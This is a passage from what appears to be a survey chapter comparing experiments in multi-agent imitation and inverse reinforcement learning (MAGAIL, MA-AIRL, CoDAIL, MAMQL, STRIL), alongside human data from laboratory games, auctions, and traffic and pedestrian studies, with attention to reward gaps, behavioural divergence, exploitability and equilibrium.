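The CoDAIL theorem describes the demonstrators, so experiments are needed to measure how closely an algorithm copies them. The best-known experiments appeared between 2018 and 2020 in the papers that introduced MAGAIL, MA-AIRL and CoDAIL. They used simulated agents with known rewards, which let researchers compare learners and demonstrators on both reward and behaviour, and the two comparisons often give different results.

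### Four tasks in a particle world

All three papers used a simple two-dimensional world that Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, in which the agents are particles that push themselves around among landmarks. There are four tasks:

| Task | Agents | What they are rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | A speaker that cannot move and a listener that can | The listener reaches one of three landmarks, but only the speaker knows which |
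| Cooperative navigation | Three agents | Each covers a different landmark, without collisions |
| Keep-away | An agent and an adversary | The agent reaches its target, and the adversary, which does not know the target, keeps it away |
| Predator-prey | Three slow predators and one faster prey | The predators touch the prey, and the prey avoids them |

Yu and colleagues left out predator-prey. For the other tasks they trained demonstrators by reinforcement learning on the true rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. Liu and colleagues used the same amount of data for all four tasks. Song and colleagues recorded 100 to 400 episodes. They trained demonstrators only for the two competitive tasks and wrote a formula for the expert policy in the cooperative ones. The learners had no access to the true rewards, and in all three papers the adversarial methods started from policies learned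 by behaviour cloning.

### Results by return

Song and colleagues compared MAGAIL with behaviour cloning by the true reward each earned, on a scale where random agents score 0 and the demonstrators 100. In cooperative navigation with 200 episodes, cloning scored 74 and the version of MAGAIL that assumes a shared reward scored 92. With 400 episodes, the scores rose to 89 and 98. The version with a separate discriminator for each agent did almost as well, although it had no information that the agents were cooperating. In cooperative communication, MAGAIL scored 98 with 200 episodes, while cloning reached only 93 with 400.

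In a separate task, two-legged walkers carried a long plank together. The demonstrators had learned on smooth ground with heavy weights, but the learners had to walk over bumps with lighter ones. Cloned walkers failed 39.8% of the time and MAGAIL walkers 26.2%. The recorded actions were too forceful for the new conditions, so copying them perfectly would not have been ideal. MAGAIL could adjust because it practised in the new environment.

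Yu and colleagues found that MA-AIRL earned slightly more than MAGAIL in every task they tried. On the same scale it scored 99 in cooperative navigation, against 97 for MAGAIL. In cooperative communication both scored above 99.9, so return could hardly separate them. For keep-away, Yu and colleagues replaced one demonstrator at a time with a learner:

| Agent | Adversary | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
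| Demonstrator | Demonstrator | −6.80 |
| MAGAIL | Demonstrator | −6.98 |
| MA-AIRL | Demonstrator | −6.79 |
| Demonstrator | MAGAIL | −6.92 |
| Demonstrator | MA-AIRL | −7.37 |

Yu and colleagues count a learner as better if it earns more or its opponent earns less, and MA-AIRL does better on both measures. In the last row, however, the MA-AIRL adversary held the agent to a lower return than the demonstrator it was copying did, so it cannot have been a very close copy. The row is also weak evidence that the demonstrators were not in equilibrium under the true reward. If the adversary gains what the agent loses, the demonstrating adversary could have gained about 0.56 by switching to the learned policy. But results varied by about 0.31 between training runs, and Yu and colleagues report only the agent's return.

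### How well MA-AIRL recovers the reward

Yu and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. Across the recorded paths, they calculated two correlations between the true return and the total learned reward. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. For MAGAIL, they used the logarithm of the discriminator's output as the learned reward.

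| Task | Pearson, MAGAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MAGAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Cooperative communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, average of both sides | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL did better throughout. In cooperative navigation, MAGAIL's correlation started high and then fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. This fits the theory that a plain discriminator loses information about the reward as imitation improves.

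These correlations are good evidence that the reward MA-AIRL recovers does more than fit the recorded actions, which is all the log-policy reward does, but they don't establish that it gives the right incentives. If three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and a method recovers 9, 10 and 0, the Pearson correlation is 0.98, but the recovered reward ranks the wrong action first. Correlations also ignore the scale of the reward, so we can't use them to judge whether a given ε is small. The weakest results come from keep-away, where the agents have opposing interests and exploitation matters most.

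### CoDAIL's two measures

Liu and colleagues used two measures. The reward gap is the absolute difference between the true reward of the learners and that of the demonstrators, averaged over five training runs. For the position divergence, they recorded where the agents went in 100 episodes, smoothed the positions into a density and calculated the KL divergence between the learners' density and the demonstrators'. They compared CoDAIL with MAGAIL, MA-AIRL and a version of CoDAIL whose policies ignore the other agents' actions. Lower is better in every row:

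| Task and measure | MA-AIRL | MAGAIL | CoDAIL, uncorrelated | CoDAIL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, reward gap | 0.780 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 0.632 | 186.0 |
| Communication, divergence | 35.5 | 34.7 | 38.0 | 6.4 | 217.5 |
| Navigation, reward gap | 6.70 | 7.60 | 6.91 | 6.25 | 322.1 |
| Navigation, divergence | 18.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 9.0 | 174.9 |
| Keep-away, reward gap | 12.27 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 0.27 | 28.3 |
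| Keep-away, divergence | 69.1 | 51.7 | 46.6 | 3.1 | 191.3 |
| Predator-prey, reward gap | 279.5 | 15.8 | 27.6 | 10.5 | 100.7 |
| Predator-prey, divergence | 71.6 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 37.6 |

In cooperative communication, CoDAIL and MAGAIL have almost the same reward gap, differing by far less than the variation between training runs. But MAGAIL's position divergence is more than five times CoDAIL's. Its listener earned about as much as the demonstrator while moving quite differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that the true reward is not the best measure of how well a method models the demonstrated interaction. For that purpose they are right, because different behaviour can earn exactly the same reward, as when drivers all keep left instead of right.

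The keep-away results show most clearly that the equilibrium theorem does not indicate which algorithm will reproduce the behaviour. The theorem applies equally to CoDAIL and its uncorrelated version, but their position divergences in keep-away are 3.1 and 46.6, respectively.

CoDAIL had an advantage in this comparison because Liu and colleagues trained the demonstrators with models that predict the other agents' actions, and CoDAIL's policies also use such models. An ordinary policy could in principle choose each action in each state as often as a policy with these models does, so the advantage probably comes from what the networks learn easily. The gap might have been smaller with demonstrators trained differently.

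### What the two measures miss

Because the reward gap is an absolute difference, earning more than the demonstrators counts against a method as much as earning less. This matters in cooperative navigation, where the demonstrators' average total reward was −178.6. MA-AIRL, MAGAIL and uncorrelated CoDAIL all did better, earning between −172.7 and −171.7, while CoDAIL did worse, earning −183.8. CoDAIL has the smallest reward gap but the lowest return of the four, and it is the only one with a positive value gap. It might still be the preferred method for modelling the demonstrators faithfully, but not for getting the landmarks covered.

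In the competitive tasks, the table gives the gap in the two sides' total reward, so errors can cancel. When both sides in keep-away act randomly, one earns 25.2 more than its demonstrator and the other 53.5 less, but the total differs by only 28.3. CoDAIL's gaps for the separate sides are also small, at 0.06 and 0.22, so its good result does not depend on cancellation.

The position divergences come from a single random seed, so we don't know how much they would vary between training runs. Their size also depends heavily on the smoothing. Liu and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing, which adds roughly d²/2 to the log density ratio at a position d smoothing widths from the nearest position in the other set. At eight widths this is 32, so a few places that only one group visits can dominate the result. The ranking is more informative than the numbers.

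Positions are also only part of behaviour. The speaker in cooperative communication never moves, so comparing positions misses its messages, which are half of the interaction. Pooling positions over time discards their order, so agents that circle a landmark clockwise can produce the same density as agents that circle it anticlockwise. The overall divergence also pools the agents, so it would not change if two agents in cooperative navigation swapped landmarks. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a separate divergence for each agent as well, which in that task averaged 23.1 for CoDAIL and between 45 and 48 for the other three methods.

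Even a divergence of zero would not protect the learners against exploitation, as the three-state game that Bergerault and colleagues constructed makes clear.

### Conflicting results for MA-AIRL

In keep-away, Yu and colleagues found that MA-AIRL did better than MAGAIL, but Liu and colleagues found a larger reward gap for MA-AIRL (12.3) than for MAGAIL (2.0). In predator-prey, MA-AIRL did worse than random agents on both measures. Most of this failure was on one side, where the reward gap was 174 for MA-AIRL and 13 for random agents. On the other side, the two were about equally far from the demonstrators.

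Differences between the tests could explain this. In keep-away, Yu and colleagues always paired a learner with a demonstrator, whereas Liu and colleagues let the learners play one another. A learner that does well against a demonstrator may do badly against an opponent that also makes mistakes. The demonstrators also performed differently in cooperative navigation, where returns are penalties. Those of Yu and colleagues incurred about 11% of the penalty that random agents did, and those of Liu and colleagues about 16%.

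Tuning is another likely cause, because adversarial training is fragile. Liu and colleagues varied how often CoDAIL updates its discriminators relative to its policies in cooperative navigation. With equal numbers of updates, the reward gap was 6.2. At a ratio of two to one it averaged 1,136, with a standard deviation of 1,503, and at four to one it was 2,949. The gap for random agents is 322, so an unsuitable setting makes CoDAIL much worse than random as well. An algorithm's developers usually have the most practice tuning it, and the results in each of the two papers favour the method it introduced. The conflict would be easier to resolve if both groups had used the same recordings and tuned every method equally.

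### What the early papers did not measure

None of the three papers reports ε, but we can calculate an upper bound on it for CoDAIL. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.05, so for an agent with five actions and 50 undiscounted steps, the bound is 0.05 × 50 × ln 5, or about 4.0. Whether this is small depends on the recovered reward, log D − log(1 − D). If the discriminator's outputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, rewards range from −2.2 to 2.2 per step, and returns over 50 steps could differ by 220. If the outputs have settled between 0.49 and 0.51, returns can differ by at most 4.0, so any behaviour would satisfy the bound.

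Liu and colleagues also found that changing λ had little effect on the reward gap in cooperative navigation. Since the bound on ε is proportional to λ, the equilibrium claim can be stronger or weaker with almost no change in performance.

The papers do not report the Nash gap of the learned policies either, although it can be estimated in simulation by freezing the learned policies of all agents but one, training the remaining agent on the true reward and recording how much its return rises. Training may not find the best response, so the result would be a lower bound on the gap. The demonstrators were also programs, so the same procedure could have tested how close they were to equilibrium under either the true or the recovered reward.

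Some of the published results give a rough lower bound on the Nash gap. Song and colleagues let agents from different methods play each other in the competitive tasks. In keep-away, a cloned agent earned 24.2 against a cloned adversary, and a MAGAIL agent with its own discriminator earned 28.7 against the same adversary. The cloned agent could therefore have gained about 4.5 by switching to the MAGAIL agent's policy, so the Nash gap of the cloned pair was probably at least that large. This bound is uncertain, because with 100 episodes for each pair the standard error of the difference is about 2.8. The MAGAIL agent had also learned to imitate, and an agent trained to exploit the adversary would presumably have gained more.

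No one studied how the other agents react after one of them leaves the recorded behaviour. The problem of unseen states may be milder here than in the games theorists have constructed, because Song and colleagues placed agents and landmarks at random in every episode, so the recordings cover many situations. But a predator that stops chasing or a speaker that sends misleading messages could still create situations that the demonstrators never faced.

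### Experiments since 2020

Later experiments used other games and found better methods. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) introduced MAMQL, which needs no discriminator. For each agent, it learns the value of every action, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do, and the agent favours actions with higher values. They tested it in three games. In Gems, two agents on a grid collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1, or cooperate to collect purple gems worth six times as much. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. In the third game, four cars cross a junction without traffic lights, earning 2 for arriving and losing 4 for a collision.

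| Average return | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Single-agent method extended to joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the demonstrators in two games but earned only 54% of their return in Overcooked. MA-AIRL did badly in all three, which supports Liu and colleagues' finding that it can fail outright. However, MA-AIRL was again run as a baseline by researchers proposing a competing method. Haynam and colleagues also list 100,000 training episodes for it in every game, which looks more like a limit on training than the point at which it converged.

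Gems also shows that return can fail to reveal a difference in behaviour. Agents trained with IQ-Learn, the extended single-agent method, earned 79% of the demonstrators' return, but on average they went only for purple gems. MAMQL's agents picked up gems of their own colour on the way, balancing shared and individual rewards. Haynam and colleagues also compared the learners' actions directly with the demonstrators' and found errors 20 to 66 times smaller for MAMQL than for the other methods. Unlike position divergence, this measure detects when two agents act differently in the same place.

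The squared error between true and recovered rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller for MAMQL. Squared error is a stricter measure than correlation because it counts errors of scale. But MAMQL's equations determine each agent's reward only on average over the other agents' actions, as in the theory of feasible rewards. A small error along the paths that agents take therefore does not guarantee the right reward for unusual combinations of actions.

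Haynam and colleagues write that their policies "empirically satisfy" a generalised version of the Nash equilibrium, but their experiments don't test whether any agent could gain by deviating. They report only returns, errors in actions and rewards, and training times. Even if four cars match the demonstrators' returns, one of them, or a fifth car, might still gain by exploiting the fact that the others always brake.

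Many recent papers also compare methods mainly by reward. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improved both MAGAIL and MA-AIRL in tasks with ten agents by using the symmetries of the task. In a rendezvous task, the improved versions received more reward at every sample size from 100 to 700 demonstrations. In another task, the original versions became unstable as the number of demonstrations grew. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) used a deception task in the particle world, in which two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to keep an adversary from finding out. Its method and one earlier multi-agent method reached the cumulative reward of agents trained on the true reward, while two other methods did not.

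Traffic simulation researchers have become more concerned with behaviour outside the recordings. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls counterfactual validity the most fundamental concern about multi-agent imitation. This means, roughly, that simulated drivers should still react realistically if one car does something new. The survey also describes diversity collapse, where all the simulated agents end up behaving alike. An average return may not reveal this, since a road full of identical careful drivers can score well.

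### Testing learners against opponents

Some newer work does measure exploitability. Experiments by both Freihaut and colleagues and by Viano and colleagues did so in small games or with demonstrators who could answer queries.

Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, used larger zero-sum games and recordings alone. The recordings came from a pool of players ranging from beginners to experts. They played each learned policy against every player in the pool and took its lowest average score. The best possible opponent would do at least as well as any player in the pool, so a lowest score of −0.8 means that the policy is exploitable by at least 0.8.

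Their method, STRIL, groups recorded games by the strategy the player seems to be using and estimates how badly each strategy loses to the players who beat it. This takes the results of only 5% of the games. STRIL then discards the recordings of the strategies that lose most heavily and applies an ordinary imitation method to the rest. For behaviour cloning, the worst scores were:

| Recordings used | Pong | Limit Texas Hold'em | Connect Four |
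|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.832 | −1.255 | −0.353 |
| Filtered by STRIL | −0.343 | 0.662 | 0.471 |
| Strongest demonstrator only | −0.044 | 0.464 | 0.407 |

In Pong and Connect Four, the score is the share of games won minus the share lost, and in poker it is the average number of chips won. Assuming no draws, the Pong policy cloned from all the recordings lost about 92% of its games against the opponent it did worst against. Filtering made the learner harder to exploit in all three games but a less faithful copy of the group as a whole, so these two goals compete when the demonstrators have mixed ability. The CoDAIL theorem does not distinguish the beginners from the experts, because under it both are near equilibrium for some reward.

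Lei and colleagues also tried a filter that discards the more random players without using any results. It usually helped, but it would be a poor choice in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play completely at random.

No opponent in the pool was trained to beat the policy, so a positive worst score does not show that the policy is safe. Viano and colleagues' Connect Four tests did include such an opponent, an approximate best response.

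## Evidence from recorded human behaviour

The simulated demonstrators pursued rewards that researchers had written. People's rewards are at best partly known, and people may not be in equilibrium under any simple reward. Laboratory games come closest to the simulations because the experimenter sets the payoffs and pays participants accordingly. Researchers who study crowds or junctions can observe only people's movements.

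### How people play games with known payoffs

For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. The total number of games includes each game twice, once from each player's side. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents, with no feedback until the end, so the data record how people play a game they have never seen.

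Each theory's score measures how far its predictions moved from a uniform guess (0%) towards those of a neural network trained on the same data (100%). Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model with noisy choices, an aversion to risk and a single step of reasoning about the opponent scored 82%.

The second model turns expected payoffs into action probabilities with the same formula as quantal response equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium model, because its players expect the opponent to choose at random instead of having correct expectations about one another. The table gives player 1's payoffs in an invented game that shows why this matters for recovering rewards. Player 2 earns more from C than from D whatever player 1 does.

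| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 20 | 40 |
| Player 1 plays B | 30 | 10 |

Player 2 will play C, so player 1 should play B. But if player 1 treats player 2's choice as a coin toss, A has an expected payoff of 30 and B has one of 20, so player 1 plays A. If we assume the players are in equilibrium, we have to conclude that player 1 likes A at least as much as B when player 2 plays C, although A actually pays 10 less. We then mistake poor reasoning for a preference, but the recovered reward still predicts player 1's next move correctly as long as the game stays the same.

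Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, tested five behavioural models and Nash equilibrium on data from ten earlier studies, scoring them on choices they had not been fitted to. Nash equilibrium did worse than the behavioural models. The best of the five, quantal level-k, combines limited reasoning with errors that are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. Quantal response equilibrium includes the errors but not the limited reasoning. McKelvey and Palfrey had found that it fits play in matching pennies much better than Nash equilibrium does, although later experiments found discrepancies. Quantal response equilibrium is probably a clear improvement on Nash equilibrium that still assumes people understand their opponents better than they do.

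The noise also varies between games. When Zhu and colleagues let the noise depend on the game and allowed two steps of reasoning, the score rose to 96%. People chose less consistently and took somewhat longer in games that were harder to think through. For inverse methods, an entropy weight λ that suits one situation may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same people.

Nash equilibrium can predict choices badly even when ε is small, because a player who picks the worse of two nearly equal actions loses little. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Levine and Fudenberg bounded how much money players in several experiments lost by not playing better. The average losses were between $0.03 and $0.64 per player, with stakes of $2 to $30. Levine and Fudenberg judged some actions by what players could have learned about their opponents, which is more lenient than judging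 them by how the opponents actually played.

### Recovering known values from people's bids

Auctions allow a more direct test, because researchers can assign each bidder a value and then try to recover it from the bids. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2017) did this with 120 people in groups of five. Each group competed for advertising positions on a simulated search page, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the bidder.

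In half the sessions, the payment rule made bidding one's true value a dominant strategy. Even in those sessions, bidders did not settle into equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the session went on.

Nisan and Noti measured each bidder's regret, which is how much more the bidder would have earned with the best fixed bid against the bids the others actually made. Regret is the gain from one kind of deviation under the assigned reward, so it comes close to a measurement of ε. In the second half of the session, bidders with the highest value gave up less than 6% of what they could have earned, while those with the lowest value bid too much and gave up more than 50%. The values were assigned at random, so differences between the people themselves cannot explain the gap.

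The researchers then recovered the values with several methods:

| Payment rule | Method | Typical error in the recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding is dominant | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Truthful bidding is dominant | Value that minimises regret | 23.4% |
| No dominant strategy | Value that minimises regret | 25.5% |
| No dominant strategy | Best response to the others' bids | 28.9% |
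| No dominant strategy | Equilibrium of the auction | 30.6% |

The equilibrium assumption did not improve the estimates under either rule. Under the first rule, the errors were about 40% for the lowest-value bidders and 13% for the highest. Under the second, the regret method's estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value. The methods fail most for the people furthest from equilibrium, who could not be identified without the assigned values.

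The equilibrium method also tests whether any set of values could make the bids consistent with the assumed equilibrium. Under the second rule, the bids passed this test in only 13.3% of the auctions. Small adjustments to the bids were enough to make the rest fit, so the equilibrium held only approximately across the auctions.

Nisan and Noti suggest that a desire to win may explain some of the overbidding. If bidders enjoy winning, their reward includes more than the coins, so a recovered value above the assigned one is partly correct.

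### Merging cars and crossing pedestrians

Outside the laboratory, researchers fit weights to a list of features and compare the model's movements with the recorded ones. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021) note in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* that many earlier driving studies modelled interaction when predicting traffic but, when inferring rewards, treated other road users as obstacles that do not react.

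*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* does not use this shortcut in its analysis of 87 recorded merges at one motorway entrance in China. The model treats the merging car and the car behind it as players, and the car in front as an obstacle. It assumes a version of quantal response equilibrium for continuous movement. Its nine features cover progress, comfort and safety, and include large accelerations and closeness to other cars.

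Over five seconds, the game model predicted positions clearly better than a model that treats the other cars as obstacles, and about as well as the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car in front that assumes no equilibrium. However, the researchers calculated these errors on the same 87 merges they had used for fitting, so the comparison measures fit rather than prediction of new merges. The game model was also the least accurate of the three on the average distance between the merging car and the car behind, which depends directly on how the two cars interact. This distance was 7.4 m in the recordings, 8.7 m in the game model, 7.0 m in the obstacle model and 6.8 m in the driver model.

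Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, apply a similar method to pedestrians, with features for the distance to the goal, the distance to other people and effort. They again assume a noisy equilibrium, but they have to adjust the randomness of the policies to keep the calculation stable, and they leave open how this affects the equilibrium. Their new dataset, Speedway, comes from a busy campus junction. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions:

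| Method | Speedway | Five older scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent, noisy equilibrium | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Trajectron++, a neural network | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Expert-Goals, a neural network | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The figures for the older scenes are averages of the five published results. The multi-agent method beats the single-agent one throughout, but the neural networks, which assume no equilibrium, do slightly better on the older scenes. The abstract reports a more than twofold improvement over the single-agent method on Speedway, but the published error there is about a third lower. The single-agent method also gives everyone the same reward, so part of its disadvantage may come from ignoring differences between people.

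The Speedway result calls for some caution. Chandra and colleagues had 20 recorded paths after cleaning the data, five in each direction. They made 500 three-person scenes by taking every combination of paths from certain sets of three directions. Unless all these people were at the junction together, many of the scenes never took place, and the people in them could not have been reacting to one another. They used 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing. If they split it by scene, nearly every test path also appeared in training.

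### Drivers at city junctions

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest comparison, in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, because they vary only the equilibrium assumption. They fitted a game to 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C., and held out another 96 for testing. Each driver minimises a cost with terms for speed, staying in lane, smooth driving, reaching the destination, keeping a gap to the car in front and avoiding crossing traffic. Each driver has up to ten parameters, including a delay in noticing what others do. The model assumes an approximate Nash equilibrium.

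In one variant, each driver plans against fixed forecasts in which the others carry on as if alone on the road. In another, all drivers minimise their total cost. The researchers also tested an inverse reinforcement learning model with one reward for everybody, and SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator based on rules. For a new vehicle, the game used the average parameters of vehicles making the same manoeuvre at the same type of junction. The errors are in metres:

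| Model | 96 new vehicles, destination known | 96 new vehicles, only route known | 819 vehicles, cross-validation, only route known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.33 | 7.42 | 7.45 |
| Fixed forecasts | 4.41 | 7.79 | 7.78 |
| Shared total cost | 4.09 | 7.91 | 7.77 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.38 |
| SUMO | 4.10 | 11.69 | 11.06 |

The researchers cross-validated the models, repeatedly fitting each to nine tenths of the data and predicting the rest. When the destination was known, the models' position errors did not differ significantly. When only the route was known, the equilibrium model was the most accurate, but its error was only about 4% lower than with fixed forecasts. The reduction was 0.47 m for vehicles that had another vehicle to interact with and 0.07 m for the others, as we would expect if drivers anticipate one another's reactions.

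That evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the fixed forecasts are crude, so a driver with better forecasts might do as well without any equilibrium. Second, removing the interaction terms raised the error from 0.88 to 1.03 m on the fitted vehicles with a partner, but made no significant difference on the 96 new vehicles, perhaps partly because that test set was smaller.

One parameter, the delay in noticing others, did not transfer to new vehicles. It improved the fit to recorded drivers, but giving new drivers their group's average delay raised the error from 7.42 to 7.66 m. Khakpour and colleagues therefore set it to zero for prediction. All the test vehicles came from the same four junctions, so we don't know how well the other parameters would transfer to another city.

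The researchers also tested for equilibrium by checking whether simulated drivers could lower their cost by changing only their own plan. In the solutions that converged, 93–94% of drivers could not lower it by more than 1%, compared with 58–60% for plans based on fixed forecasts. Nobody measured how much the recorded drivers could have gained by changing their plans. Both models fitted the recordings to within about a metre, so a good fit is poor evidence of equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium as a way of computing how conflicts resolve, "not as a claim that drivers solve games".

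### Rewards and reactions that the recordings do not reveal

The junction study includes an unusually clear example of recordings that do not fully determine the reward. One weight sets how strongly a driver avoids a predicted conflict with crossing traffic. It matters only when two vehicles are due to pass within a few metres of each other, but the typical predicted separation in the recordings was 9–13 m. For 71% of the drivers tested, changing this weight made almost no difference to the fit.

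The choice of weight made a large difference in situations the drivers had not faced. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted their timing to create 93 much closer encounters. Of these, 48% ended in a collision with the weight at 10, 43% at 100, and 12% at 1,000. Real drivers surely don't crash in almost half of their close encounters, so the lower weights are implausible, but we know this from general experience of traffic, not from the recordings.

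The researchers therefore chose this weight and the one for smooth steering to meet safety and comfort targets. The collisions disappeared when they also increased the penalty for contact. The two chosen weights slightly reduced the cross-validated error as well, from 7.45 to 7.29 m. The researchers chose part of this reward themselves, so better prediction does not show that a reward is the drivers' own.

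Checking a recovered reward directly requires a known reward to compare it with. Neumeyer and colleagues developed their method with human behaviour in mind, but they verified the rewards it recovered in two-agent simulations, where the true rewards were known. In the auction experiment, the assigned values provided this comparison. The true rewards of drivers and pedestrians are unknown, and holding back more recordings for testing does not reveal them.

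Reactions to deviations are easier to study in principle, because researchers could stage the deviations, for instance by putting a car that doesn't give way in a driving simulator. Ordinary recordings contain few such events. This matters for the robots that Chandra and colleagues hope to guide through crowds. Their recordings show how people make room for each other, but not whether pedestrians would keep stepping aside for a robot that never gives way or learn to block its path.
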